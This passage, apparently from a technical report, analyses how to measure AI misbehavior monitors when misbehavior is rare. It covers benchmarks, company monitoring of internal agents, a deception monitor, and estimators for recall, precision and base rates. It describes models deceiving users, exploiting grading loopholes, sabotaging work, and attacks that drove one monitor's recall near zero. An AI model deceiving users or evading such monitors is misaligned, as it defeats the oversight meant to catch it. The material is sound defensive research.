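Reporting recall at a fixed, low false positive rate is therefore more informative than AUROC. Pramod and colleagues do this in their benchmark of about 6,200 conversations, and they avoid F1 because it depends on how common harmful conversations are in the test set. However, they allow a false positive rate of up to 10%, which is far too high when misbehavior is rare.

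Measuring recall at a much lower false positive rate requires a large benign set. With 1,000 benign transcripts, a false positive rate of 0.1% means one false alarm, so a single odd transcript can determine the threshold.

### Two benchmarks with many bad cases

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors. Its 3,010 samples consist of 1,505 misbehaving responses, each paired with a benign response to the same task. The misbehavior includes unsafe answers, insecure code, reasoning swayed by misleading hints, and responses that exploit loopholes in how a task is graded.

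Monitors missed from under 10% to about 70% of misbehavior. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. Asking monitors to quote evidence for their verdicts helped them catch safety violations but made false alarms much more common.

Yang and colleagues also trained a small model on examples of misbehavior, and the improvement mostly did not carry over to other kinds. After training on insecure code, the model caught essentially all insecure code in the test and flagged 3% of benign code, but it missed 86% of the coding responses that exploited loopholes. A developer that planted only insecure code would therefore measure nearly 100% recall, while the monitor's recall on real misbehavior could be anywhere from 14% to 100%, depending on the mix of the two types.

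Half of the samples in *AutoMonitor-Bench* contain misbehavior, so a monitor with 100% recall and a 3% false positive rate has a precision of 97% on this benchmark. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, its precision would be 0.33%. The benchmark is also too small to identify a monitor that would be precise at that base rate. A monitor that made no mistakes on any of the 3,010 samples could still have a false positive rate of 0.2%, and so a precision of about 4.8%.

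Pairing each example of misbehavior with a benign response on the same topic prevents a monitor from doing well just by recognizing risky topics. But the benign samples then also come from tasks chosen to elicit misbehavior. Most live traffic is more ordinary, so the false positive rate there may be quite different.

*PreAct-Bench* sets a harder task, in which the monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict whether an unethical act will follow. Its 1,000 action sequences cover five areas, including law and cybersecurity, and come in pairs, one ethical and one leading to an unethical act. People averaged an F1 of 0.907. The best model, GPT-5-mini, scored 0.852, but the researchers had also used it to write the sequences.

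The benchmark's results include precision at a base rate of 8% and the share of unethical sequences missed. We can use these to calculate precision at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Model used as monitor | F1 on the test | Recall | Precision at 8% | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 69% | 100% | at least about 1.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.796 | 73% | 89% | 0.94% |
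| gpt-oss-120B | 0.455 | 38% | 90% | 0.98% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.727 | 68% | 45% | 0.09% |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 86% | 35% | 0.06% |

No model met the researchers' own standard of at least 75% recall and 70% precision. GPT-5.4 had no false alarms on the 500 ethical sequences, but with so few sequences, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Its precision could therefore be as low as 1.1% if 1 in 10,000 sequences contained misbehavior.

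F1 on a balanced test is a poor guide to which monitor to deploy. Gemma3-27B has the highest F1 in the table, but when misbehavior is rare, a flag from gpt-oss-120B is about 16 times as likely to be correct as one from Gemma3-27B. A monitor that flagged every sequence would have an F1 of 0.667, higher than GPT-4o's 0.613.

A base rate of 8% is 80,000 times higher than one in a million. At one in a million, the precision figures in the last column would fall by another factor of about 100. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct looks precise at 8%, but at one in a million only about one in 10,500 of its flags would be correct.

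### An upper limit from the flag rate

A developer can put a limit on precision without measuring either recall or the false positive rate. If a monitor flags a share r of all transcripts, N transcripts produce N × r flags, of which N × π × t are real. Dividing the second number by the first gives

**precision = π × t ÷ r**

Recall can't exceed 100%, so

**precision ≤ π ÷ r**

In the running example, the base rate is 0.01% and the flag rate is 0.1%, so precision cannot exceed 10%. The true figure is 5% because recall is 50%.

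Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gives flag rates for two monitors that check how the company's staff use AI agents. The first reads what the model writes, including its reasoning, but not the prompt. Anthropic tested it on several sets of planted cases.

| What the monitor read | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Synthetic single completions | 72% |
| Conversations from SHADE-Arena, a set of tests with hidden harmful goals | 96% |
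| A modified version of the SHADE-Arena conversations | 97% |
| Conversations with models trained to misbehave | 3 of 3 |
| Internal traffic | 1.2% |

If 1 in 10,000 items of internal traffic contained misbehavior, at most one in 120 of this monitor's flags (0.83%) could be real. At one in a million, the limit would be one in 12,000. Accounting for recall changes this little, since precision at 1 in 10,000 would be 0.6% with 72% recall and 0.81% with 97%. For half of the flags to be real, at least 0.6% of traffic would have to contain misbehavior.

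However, the 1.2% and the recall figures may not use the same units. The 72% is a share of single completions, while the higher figures are shares of whole conversations, which give the monitor several chances to flag something. If the 1.2% counts single completions, the 72% is the only recall figure that can be paired with it.

Anthropic uses the first monitor as a screen and sends everything it flags to a second one, which also reads prompts. An early version of the second monitor flagged 0.3% of traffic, and the version in use in April flagged 1%. Recall on a set of synthetic dangerous transcripts rose from 92% to 100%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, those figures imply that precision fell from 3.1% to 1%. The versions ran at different times, so changes in the traffic could account for some of the increase in flags.

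A further stage filters out 95% of the second monitor's flags. If 1% of traffic reaches this stage, 0.05% remains, and the upper limit on precision at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 rises from 1% to 20%. To check that the filter keeps real cases, Anthropic added five planted transcripts to a day's traffic, and four passed through. The Wilson interval for 4 out of 5 runs from 38% to 96%, so precision after filtering would be between 7.5% and 19%. Anthropic also updates the filters regularly without measuring how this affects recall.

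At the end of the process, researchers read roughly 50 trajectories a week, each a record of one agent's run. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's later report, gives about the same figure for August. If the running example's 10 million transcripts, with 1,000 real cases among them, were one week's traffic, researchers who read 50 transcripts could find at most 5% of the cases.

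Sampling traffic before monitoring also reduces the share of cases caught. In April, the second monitor read 25% of the action-taking transcripts from the most common agent software, but only 0.2% of some other traffic. Even a perfect monitor would catch only about 0.2% of the cases in that other traffic, although random sampling would not affect its precision. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later expansion of monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

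Rearranging the equation for precision also gives an estimate of the base rate, which is precision × flag rate ÷ recall. Suppose reviewers find that 5% of the running example's flags are real. With a flag rate of 0.1%, the base rate must be at least 0.005%. If planted cases also show that recall is 50%, the estimate is 0.01%, which matches the example's true base rate. This estimate is reliable only if the monitor catches planted and real cases equally often.

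### Testing on real cases and unfamiliar ones

A developer that has found some real cases can check whether its monitor catches them as often as it catches planted ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on tests of that model, includes such a comparison. The monitor rates the behavior of internal coding agents on a severity scale from 0 to 4, and people mainly review transcripts rated 3 or 4.

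The monitor caught 100% and 99.1% of the misbehavior in two planted sets. OpenAI also ran it ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as severity 3, and it rated them 3 or higher in 97.6% of runs. On 63 real transcripts that staff considered borderline, the figure was 69%.

Testing 21 transcripts ten times each gives less information than testing 210 different transcripts once. If we treated all 210 results as independent, the Wilson interval for recall would be 94.5% to 99.0%. If each transcript nearly always gets the same result, the interval is closer to 81% to 99.7%. Neither interval accounts for how people found the transcripts, and misbehavior that staff already know about is probably easier to spot than misbehavior nobody has noticed.

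OpenAI also tested how the monitor might handle kinds of misbehavior that its developers hadn't thought of. For each labelled example, the company removed nearly all the information about that type of misbehavior from the monitor's instructions, then ran the monitor again. The monitor still rated 95% of severity-3 cases at 2 or higher, but rated fewer than half of them at 3 or higher. Most unfamiliar cases could therefore be detected and still not reach a person. OpenAI says it is developing extra stages that would pass on unusual cases with lower ratings.

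In a separate test on recreated coding sessions, the monitor rated 0.01% of the model's final turns 3 and none 4. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, every flag could be correct, so this flag rate puts no useful limit on precision. At a base rate of 1 in a million, precision could be at most 1%.

### How well planted cases stand in for real ones

Measured recall depends heavily on which cases the testers plant. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, found that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of planted cases on the same 30 tasks, depending on which set of cases they planted. In Anthropic's tests of its second monitor, recall was above 90% on many sets but close to 0% for the best attack strategy an outside tester devised.

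The range of recall that Griffin and colleagues found affects the number of missed cases much more than it affects precision. If recall is 77% instead of 99.8%, precision at a low base rate falls by a factor of only about 1.3, but the number of missed cases rises by a factor of 115. Precision would fall sharply only if real misbehavior resembled the cases that the monitor almost never catches.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, criticizes how Anthropic and OpenAI report such tests and argues that outsiders can't judge the monitoring from what the companies have published. A monitor may flag a planted case that a later filter discards, so the monitor's recall can be much higher than that of the whole process. OpenAI also reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but GovAI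 notes that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehavior.

It recommends that companies make planted cases resemble the attacks they are worried about and follow them through every stage. It says companies should publish the share of planted cases that reaches human reviewers and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also asks them to report how much of each type of traffic they monitor and how long detection takes.

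A planted case can be missed at each stage, and the losses compound. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of planted cases, a filter keeps 80% of those, and reviewers recognize 55% of the cases that reach them, which is about the rate at which auditors recognized sabotage in the study from the first section. About 40% of the planted cases would then lead to action. Anthropic's test with five transcripts covered the first two stages but did not measure whether a reviewer would have recognized the four transcripts that passed both.

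Planted cases that reach reviewers must not count towards the monitor's precision. If four of the 50 trajectories in a week's reading are planted, counting them as real misbehavior would add 8 percentage points to the precision estimate. The developer should therefore record which cases are planted, without showing the record to the reviewers.

A correct flag can still come too late to prevent harm. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, a monitor gets credit under one measure only if its first flag comes after the agent commits to something harmful and no later than the action that completes the harm. When a user split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, all the monitors they tested did poorly on this measure, including some with a high AUROC.

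Despite these problems, planted cases may be the only way to estimate recall for a kind of misbehavior that has not yet occurred. Griffin and colleagues point out that a developer may need to know whether its monitor would catch the most dangerous actions before any real example exists. Real incidents involving an older model are useful, but a new model may misbehave differently. Griffin and colleagues therefore want developers to explain why their planted cases are good evidence about the real ones, though they consider doing so convincingly an open problem.

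Even when real cases exist, finding enough of them can be impractical. With 100 planted cases, a developer can measure recall on those kinds of cases to within about 10 percentage points, and can repeat the test whenever it changes the monitor.

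## Carrying a precision figure to traffic with a different base rate

A developer that has measured a monitor's precision on one product may want to know its precision on another, where misbehavior is rarer. A difference in base rate between the test data and the monitored traffic is called prevalence shift.

The usual correction assumes that only the proportions change. Real cases get the same spread of scores as before, and so do benign transcripts, but the traffic contains more of one and less of the other. Recall and the false positive rate then stay the same at any threshold, and so does their ratio. Write π₁ for the old base rate and π₂ for the new one. From the odds form of Bayes' rule in the first section,

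**new odds that a flag is real = old odds × [π₂ ÷ (1 − π₂)] ÷ [π₁ ÷ (1 − π₁)]**

In the running example, a base rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 makes the odds ten times higher, which gives the 35% precision in the first section's table. The formula requires the base rate of the data used to measure the old precision, but not recall or the false positive rate.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) calls this assumption label shift. Its example is a pneumonia outbreak, which gives more people the disease without changing how it looks on an X-ray. Strictly, label shift requires all the characteristics of both real cases and benign transcripts to stay the same. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) uses a weaker version, which only requires the distribution of scores within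 each group to stay the same.

### The deception monitor in the GPT-5 system card

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs that the model is deceiving the user, for example about actions it has taken. OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84% on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. The card does not give the set's size or the share of its conversations that were deceptive. On a separate set of conversations representative of real traffic, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from an older model, o3, and 2.1% of those from gpt-5-thinking.

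Suppose the 81% and 84% also held on o3's traffic. The other rates follow.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that are real flags | 81% × 4.8% | 3.89% |
| Base rate | 3.89% ÷ 84% | 4.63% |
| Responses that are false flags | 19% × 4.8% | 0.91% |
| False positive rate | 0.91% ÷ 95.37% | 0.96% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 84% ÷ 0.96% | about 88 |

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the odds that a flag is real would be 88 to 99,999. Precision would be about 0.09%, or one real case in roughly 1,100 flags. That result depends on five assumptions:

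- The precision and recall from the internal set also held on o3's traffic.
- Figures measured on conversations apply to single responses, the unit of the 4.8%.
- OpenAI's labels were correct.
- Recall and the false positive rate would be the same on the new traffic.
- The rare deception would be of the same kinds, in the same mix, as the deception in the test.

The flag rates give a partial check on the first assumption. If a monitor flags real cases more often than benign ones, its false positive rate cannot exceed its flag rate. So if this monitor had the same error rates on both models' traffic, its false positive rate was at most 2.1%. The table shows what different test sets would imply.

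| Deceptive share of the test set | Implied false positive rate | Precision at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 0.96% | 0.09% |
| 9.6% | 2.1% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 20% | 0.004% |

If more than about 10% of the test conversations were deceptive, the monitor must have had a lower false positive rate on real traffic than in the test. Bad cases often make up far more than 10% of a test set, so the monitor's error rates may well have differed between the test and real traffic.

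The monitor's precision also can't be 81% for both models if its error rates were constant. With a recall of 84% and a false positive rate of 0.96%, a flag rate of 2.1% implies that 1.4% of gpt-5-thinking's responses were deceptive and that only 55% of the flags were correct. Deception would then have fallen by 70% from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, although flags fell by only 56%.

The last assumption matters because OpenAI counted several types of deception together, some of them relatively minor. Suppose a developer cares only about a serious type that occurs in 1 in 100,000 responses, while minor deception stays as common as it was with o3. Flags for minor deception would count as false alarms. With 4.8% of responses flagged, precision for the serious type could not exceed 0.02%.

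### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

The conversion also needs the new base rate. The flag rate is a poor substitute, as Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. Their correction starts from the two sources of flags. If r is the flag rate, t is recall and f is the false positive rate, then

**r = π × t + (1 − π) × f**

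Solving for the base rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

**π = (r − f) ÷ (t − f)**

In the running example, the flag rate is 0.100%. Planted cases give a recall of 50%, and benign transcripts give a false positive rate of 0.095%. The estimated base rate is 0.005% ÷ 49.9%, or 0.01%. This is correct, but a tiny change in the assumed false positive rate would make it badly wrong.

| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated base rate | Implied precision |
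|---|---|---|
| 0.085% | 0.03% | 15% |
| 0.090% | 0.02% | 10% |
| 0.095% | 0.01% | 5% |
| 0.100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.105% | −0.01% | impossible |

The estimate collapses because it depends on the small difference between the overall flag rate and the false positive rate, which are nearly equal. When misbehavior is rare, the percentage error in the estimated base rate is roughly the percentage error in the false positive rate multiplied by the number of false flags per real one. With 19 false flags for each real one, a 5% error becomes a 95% error. Errors in recall matter much less. If the developer assumed a recall of 40% instead of 50%, the estimated base rate would be 0.0125%, and the implied precision would hardly change.

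Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance when the error rates are themselves estimates. For n transcripts of traffic, m₁ real cases in the test and m₀ benign ones, it is

**[r(1 − r) ÷ n + t(1 − t)π² ÷ m₁ + f(1 − f)(1 − π)² ÷ m₀] ÷ (t − f)²**

With the previous section's test of 200 planted cases and 20,000 benign transcripts, the standard error is 0.044 percentage points, more than four times the base rate, and nearly all of it comes from the benign transcripts. Even if the developer knew both error rates exactly, chance variation in the number of false alarms among 10 million transcripts would leave an interval of about 0.006% to 0.014%.

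Edwards and colleagues' example shows the same fragility with a more common condition. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. In a separate study, the test had given one false positive among 32 women without HIV, so the corrected estimate of prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The estimate would have been 5.7% with no false positives among the 32, and negative with two.

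Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when correcting an AI judge that decides whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper are similar. The judge had wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so any match rate below 3.2% becomes an estimate of zero. For a monitor, reporting zero could hide a useful warning. Edwards and colleagues point out that an impossible estimate may mean the error rates came from data unlike the traffic. The formula also can't correct the results of a monitor that raises no flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem in a batch of conversations with transaction agents, where the automated check reported no defects.

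A higher threshold makes the estimator more stable. In the running example, 320 of the 1,000 high-scored flags are real cases, so there are about two false flags for each real one. If the developer used only those flags, a 5% error in the false positive rate at that threshold would change the estimated base rate by about 11% instead of 95%. The developer would need to know recall at the higher threshold, which is 32%.

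### Correcting the flag rate with labels from the same traffic

If reviewers can label a random sample of the new traffic, the developer can instead use prediction-powered inference. This method takes the flag rate in all the new traffic and subtracts the amount by which the flag rate exceeds the rate of real cases in the labelled sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples.

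However, neither method helps much when most flags are false. With 20,000 random labels in the running example, Chen and colleagues' formulas give a standard error of about 0.044 points for Rogan-Gladen and 0.022 for prediction-powered inference. Simply counting the real cases in the same sample, without using the monitor, would give 0.007. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference counts each flag as about 0.05 of a case instead of a whole one, but its variance is only about 2.5% lower than that of a simple count. Importance sampling would make better use of the labels.

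Rogan-Gladen's main advantage is that its labels can come from data with a different base rate from the traffic being monitored. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared it with a method that converts an AI judge's scores to expected outcomes. As the share of positive cases in the labelled data moved between 30% and 70%, Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007, while the other method's reached 0.14. These base rates were thousands of times higher than the running example's, so the false positive rate mattered far less than it does there.

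Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest apply the correction only once their AI labeller's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured violation rate. In the running example, the false positive rate is 95% of the flag rate.

### Using every score

Rogan-Gladen reduces each score to a yes or no. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the scores themselves, which must be accurate probabilities at the old base rate. They correct each score for the new base rate with the odds formula given earlier. If a monitor trained on data in which half the transcripts were bad gives a transcript a 99% chance of being bad, the chance at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 is about 1%.

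When the new base rate is unknown, they find it by repetition:

1. Start with the base rate of the training data.
2. Correct every transcript's score for the current base rate.
3. Average the corrected scores to get a new base rate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the base rate stops changing.

This is an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. It looks for the base rate that makes the observed scores most likely, but it can stop at a local maximum instead.

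Saerens and colleagues tested it on artificial data with a neural network trained on 500 examples of each of two classes. They compared it with the confusion-matrix method, which is the same as Rogan-Gladen when there are two classes. Each test set had 1,000 items, and they averaged the results over ten runs.

| True share of the first class | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate |
|---|---|---|
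| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |

EM was more accurate at the lower shares, but both methods overestimated them. An estimate that is off by 4.7 percentage points is tolerable when the true share is 10% but useless when it is 0.01%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that EM needs fully calibrated scores, which match the actual frequencies, to reach the right answer. When misbehavior is rare, nearly all the scores being averaged belong to benign transcripts, so a slight upward bias in them can outweigh the real cases. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) gives theoretical support for the method's observed robustness, but robustness to small errors is not enough when the share being estimated is even smaller than those errors.

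The method of Lipton and colleagues extends the confusion-matrix approach to any number of classes. The developer measures how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class, then solves for the class proportions that would produce the answers seen in the new traffic. The classifier can be uncalibrated and even inaccurate, as long as its answers differ enough between classes for the equations to have one solution.

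Their error bound shows why rare classes are difficult. It grows with 1 ÷ σ², where σ measures how well the labelled data separates the classes. Even for a perfect classifier, σ is only as large as the rarest class's share of the labelled data. If that share is 1 in 10,000, then 1 ÷ σ² is 100 million. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend labelled data with equal numbers from each class, which a developer can approach by adding planted cases. Misbehavior is still rare in the traffic, however, so the method can still give it a negative weight, which Lipton and colleagues set to zero.

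They also propose testing for a shift by comparing a classifier's outputs in two periods. In the first section, when the running example's base rate fell to one in a million, the monitor raised about 500 fewer flags. That difference is about 3.5 standard errors, so the test would probably detect it. But the test couldn't distinguish it from the effect of a small fall in the false positive rate, from 0.095% to 0.090%.

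### Intervals that allow for few cases

Recent work has concentrated on stating the uncertainty accurately. Igiraneza and colleagues divide scores into bins and use Bayesian inference to estimate the base rate and how each group is spread across the bins. The resulting interval includes uncertainty from both the labelled data and the new traffic. In several experiments, they tested the method on samples of 250 or 1,000 items. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, samples that small would usually contain no real cases.

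Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, avoid the unstable division. They put a confidence interval around every measured rate, then keep every set of class weights that is consistent with those intervals. A class's weight is its share of the new traffic divided by its share of the labelled data. The resulting intervals are valid at any sample size and never wider than those of an earlier method that solves the equations directly.

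In the running example, the same idea leaves precision poorly determined. With 19 false alarms in 20,000 benign transcripts, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the false positive rate is 0.057% to 0.148%. With 100 of 200 planted cases flagged, the interval for recall is 43% to 57%. If the monitor flags 0.1% of the new traffic, these figures are consistent with any base rate from zero to about 0.1%, and with any precision from zero to 43%. Reading 60 flags from the new traffic, as in the second section, would give a much narrower interval for precision.

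Li and colleagues' constraints limit the weight of bad cases only loosely when the labelled data contains almost none of them. The upper limit on a class's weight comes from the lower limits on how often that class appears in the labelled data. If the class never appears there, those lower limits are zero and its weight has no upper limit.

### Counting missed cases with two monitors

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can estimate how many cases a monitor missed without reading unflagged transcripts. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A developer can run two monitors on the same traffic and review the flags from both:

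**total cases ≈ (cases A caught × cases B caught) ÷ cases both caught**

Suppose monitor A catches 500 real cases, monitor B catches 400, and 200 of those cases are caught by both. The estimated total number of real cases is 500 × 400 ÷ 200, or 1,000. A caught half of the cases B found, so its estimated recall is 50%. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* considers the similar medical problem of judging two tests when only patients with a positive result get a confirmatory examination.

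The formula is accurate only if B's chance of catching a case does not depend on whether A caught it. This condition often doesn't hold, because some misbehavior is easier for any monitor to spot. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 cases are obvious and 500 are subtle.

| | A catches | B catches | Both catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 obvious cases | 450 | 375 | about 338 |
| 500 subtle cases | 50 | 25 | about 2 |
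| Total | 500 | 400 | 340 |

The estimated total is now 500 × 400 ÷ 340, or about 590, and A's recall appears to be 85% instead of 50%. If neither monitor could catch the subtle cases, the estimate would leave them out, however many there were. Two monitors built on the same model or prompted in similar ways are especially likely to share blind spots. The estimate can also be too high. If A reads the model's reasoning and B reads only its actions, each may catch cases the other misses, making the estimated total larger than the true one.

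When cases are very rare, the overlap between monitors is also too small to give a reliable estimate of the total. If there are 10 cases and two monitors independently catch 5 and 4 of them, the most likely overlap is 2, which gives the correct total of 10. But there is about a 24% chance that the overlap is 1, which gives an estimate of 20, and the same chance that it is 3, which gives about 7.

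### Forecasting behavior that tests have not produced

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a model will misbehave after release when it has not done so in testing. For each test query, the paper measures the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the behavior. Even a query that the model almost always refuses may have an elicitation probability of one in a million. The paper then uses the highest probabilities in the test to predict still higher ones in a larger set of queries.

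The prediction relies on a pattern from extreme value theory. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Far enough into the tail, −log(−log Q(n)) rises in a straight line with log n. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to larger n.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries increases tenfold. If the pattern continues, it will shrink to 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The most dangerous query in 100,000 would then produce the behavior about 1.7% of the time.

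Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the test queries.

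The method also forecast the share of queries with an elicitation probability above a set level, such as 50%, which is a more relevant test for a monitor's precision. These forecasts were off by an average factor of six or seven, compared with 2,000 or more for the log-normal curve. In multiple-choice tests of misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the method's average error was a factor of about 11.

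If a developer's forecast of the base rate were off by a factor of six in either direction, a predicted precision of 5% could actually be anywhere from 0.9% to 24%. The base rate is also a slightly different quantity, because it is the average elicitation probability over all queries and so includes small contributions from many queries that rarely produce the behavior.

Jones and colleagues made forecasts for query sets up to about a thousand times the size of the test set, assuming that test queries came from the same distribution as later ones and that users did not adapt to the model. A developer might want to extend the curve of a monitor's scores in the same way, to estimate the false positive rate at thresholds too high to test directly, but Jones and colleagues did not evaluate this different use of the method. The highest scores in live traffic may also come from a mixture of real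 misbehavior and unusual benign work, which a single curve might fit badly.

### When the score distributions change

A new model's misbehavior can look different to the monitor, so a lower flag rate alone doesn't show that misbehavior has become rarer. In the GPT-5 example, the fall in flags from 4.8% to 2.1% could mean that gpt-5-thinking deceived users less, but a fall in recall from 84% to 26% would have produced the same flag rate if deception had stayed at 4.6% of responses. Other tests make a real improvement more plausible. When OpenAI disabled the models' browsing tools, for example, o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 11%.

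New kinds of benign work change the false positive rate. Suppose 1% of the running example's traffic shifts to security testing, where the monitor flags 2% of benign transcripts. This adds about 2,000 false alarms, and precision falls from 5% to 4.2%. A developer that still assumed a false positive rate of 0.095% would attribute the extra flags to misbehavior. Its Rogan-Gladen estimate of the base rate would rise from 0.01% to 0.048%, and the implied precision would rise to 20% even though actual precision had fallen.

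Edwards and colleagues recommend applying the correction separately to groups with different error rates. The developer could treat security testing and other work as separate groups if it had enough benign transcripts from each to measure both false positive rates.

Recall falls when users adapt to the monitor. Suppose people who misuse the model learn what the monitor looks for, and recall drops from 50% to 10% while the amount of misuse stays the same. The monitor now catches 100 cases instead of 500, and precision falls to about 1%. A developer that still assumed 50% recall would estimate that there were only 200 cases and conclude that misuse had fallen by 80%.

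A small random sample of flags from the new traffic can reveal such problems. Suppose the developer expects a base rate of 1 in 1,000 on a new product and therefore predicts a precision of 35%. If reviewers read 60 flags and find three real cases, the Wilson interval for precision is 1.7% to 13.7%, which rules out the prediction. The sample cannot show whether the base rate was lower than expected or the monitor's error rates had changed, but it gives the developer a better estimate of precision to use in the meantime.

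## When the reference labels are wrong

The earlier sections mostly assumed that reviewers label every transcript correctly. When nearly all flags are false alarms, even a careful reviewer's mistakes can outnumber the real cases. At a base rate of one in a million, the running example's monitor raises about 9,500 false alarms and 5 real flags, a precision of about 0.05%. Suppose a reviewer recognizes all 5 real cases but wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms, or 95 of them. The reviewer then reports 100 real cases and a precision of about 1%, which is 20 times the true value.

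The same error rate distorts the results more in unflagged traffic. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the monitor misses 500 cases among 9,990,000 unflagged transcripts. A reviewer who wrongly confirmed 1% of the benign ones would add about 100,000 false cases, and the monitor's recall would appear to be 0.6% instead of 50%. Ordinary transcripts are easier to judge than false alarms, so the error rate may be lower, but even at 0.3% the reviewer would add about 30,000 false cases. To keep the false cases below a tenth of the real missed cases, the reviewer would have to make fewer than one such mistake per 200,000 transcripts.

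Reviewers also reject real cases, which lowers the reported precision. In the sabotage study from the first section, auditors recognized about 55% of sabotaged assignments. The table combines that figure with a 1% rate of wrong confirmations.

| Base rate | True precision | Reported, if reviewers confirm all real cases | Reported, if they confirm 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 5.9% | 3.7% |
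| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 1.05% | 1.03% |

This reviewer's two kinds of mistake cancel out when the monitor's precision is about 2.2%. The reviewer reports too many real cases when precision is lower and too few when it is higher.

### Correcting for the reviewer's mistakes

Write a for the share of real cases that the reviewer confirms, and b for the share of false alarms that the reviewer wrongly confirms. If p is the true precision, then

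**reported precision = p × a + (1 − p) × b**

**p = (reported precision − b) ÷ (a − b)**

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator from the previous section, applied to the reviewer instead of the monitor, so a small error in b can again outweigh the real cases.

At a base rate of one in a million, the developer would need to know b to within about 0.026 percentage points to estimate precision to within half its value. That would take about 550,000 known false alarms. Even perfect knowledge of b would not be enough, because the number of mistaken confirmations among 9,500 false alarms would vary by about 19 in either direction by chance, and there are only 5 real cases. The correction is practical at a precision of 5%, where about 380 known false alarms would limit the error from b to one percentage point.

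*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. The formula was written for AI judges but also applies to human reviewers. In simulations with 200 labels for measuring the error rates, the paper's 95% intervals covered the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals from uncorrected labels almost never did. The paper also shows how to divide those labels between known real cases and known false alarms. For a precision of 5% and the reviewer who confirms 55% of real cases, the best mix is about four known false alarms for each known real case.

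### Reading the apparent positives again

Adding a second reviewer removes most mistaken confirmations if the two reviewers err independently. Suppose each reviewer confirms 90% of real cases and 1% of false alarms. At a misbehavior rate of one in a million, a single reviewer would confirm 4 or 5 real cases and 95 false alarms. If the developer counts only flags that both reviewers confirm, about 4 real cases and 1 false alarm remain.

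To find the flags that both reviewers confirm, the second reviewer only needs to read the 100 or so that the first reviewer confirmed. Even at half an hour each, that takes about 50 hours, whereas reading all 9,500 flags would take another 790. This can't recover real cases that the first reviewer rejected, so the second reviewer should also read a random sample of the rejected flags. Mixing these in unlabeled also keeps the second reviewer from assuming that every flag is probably real.

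Independence between reviewers' errors is a strong assumption, because some benign transcripts would fool almost anyone. If 0.5% of false alarms look so bad that every reviewer confirms them, about 48 mistaken confirmations will remain no matter how many people review them. More information, such as the user's explanation or the logs of what the agent's commands did, helps with these cases.

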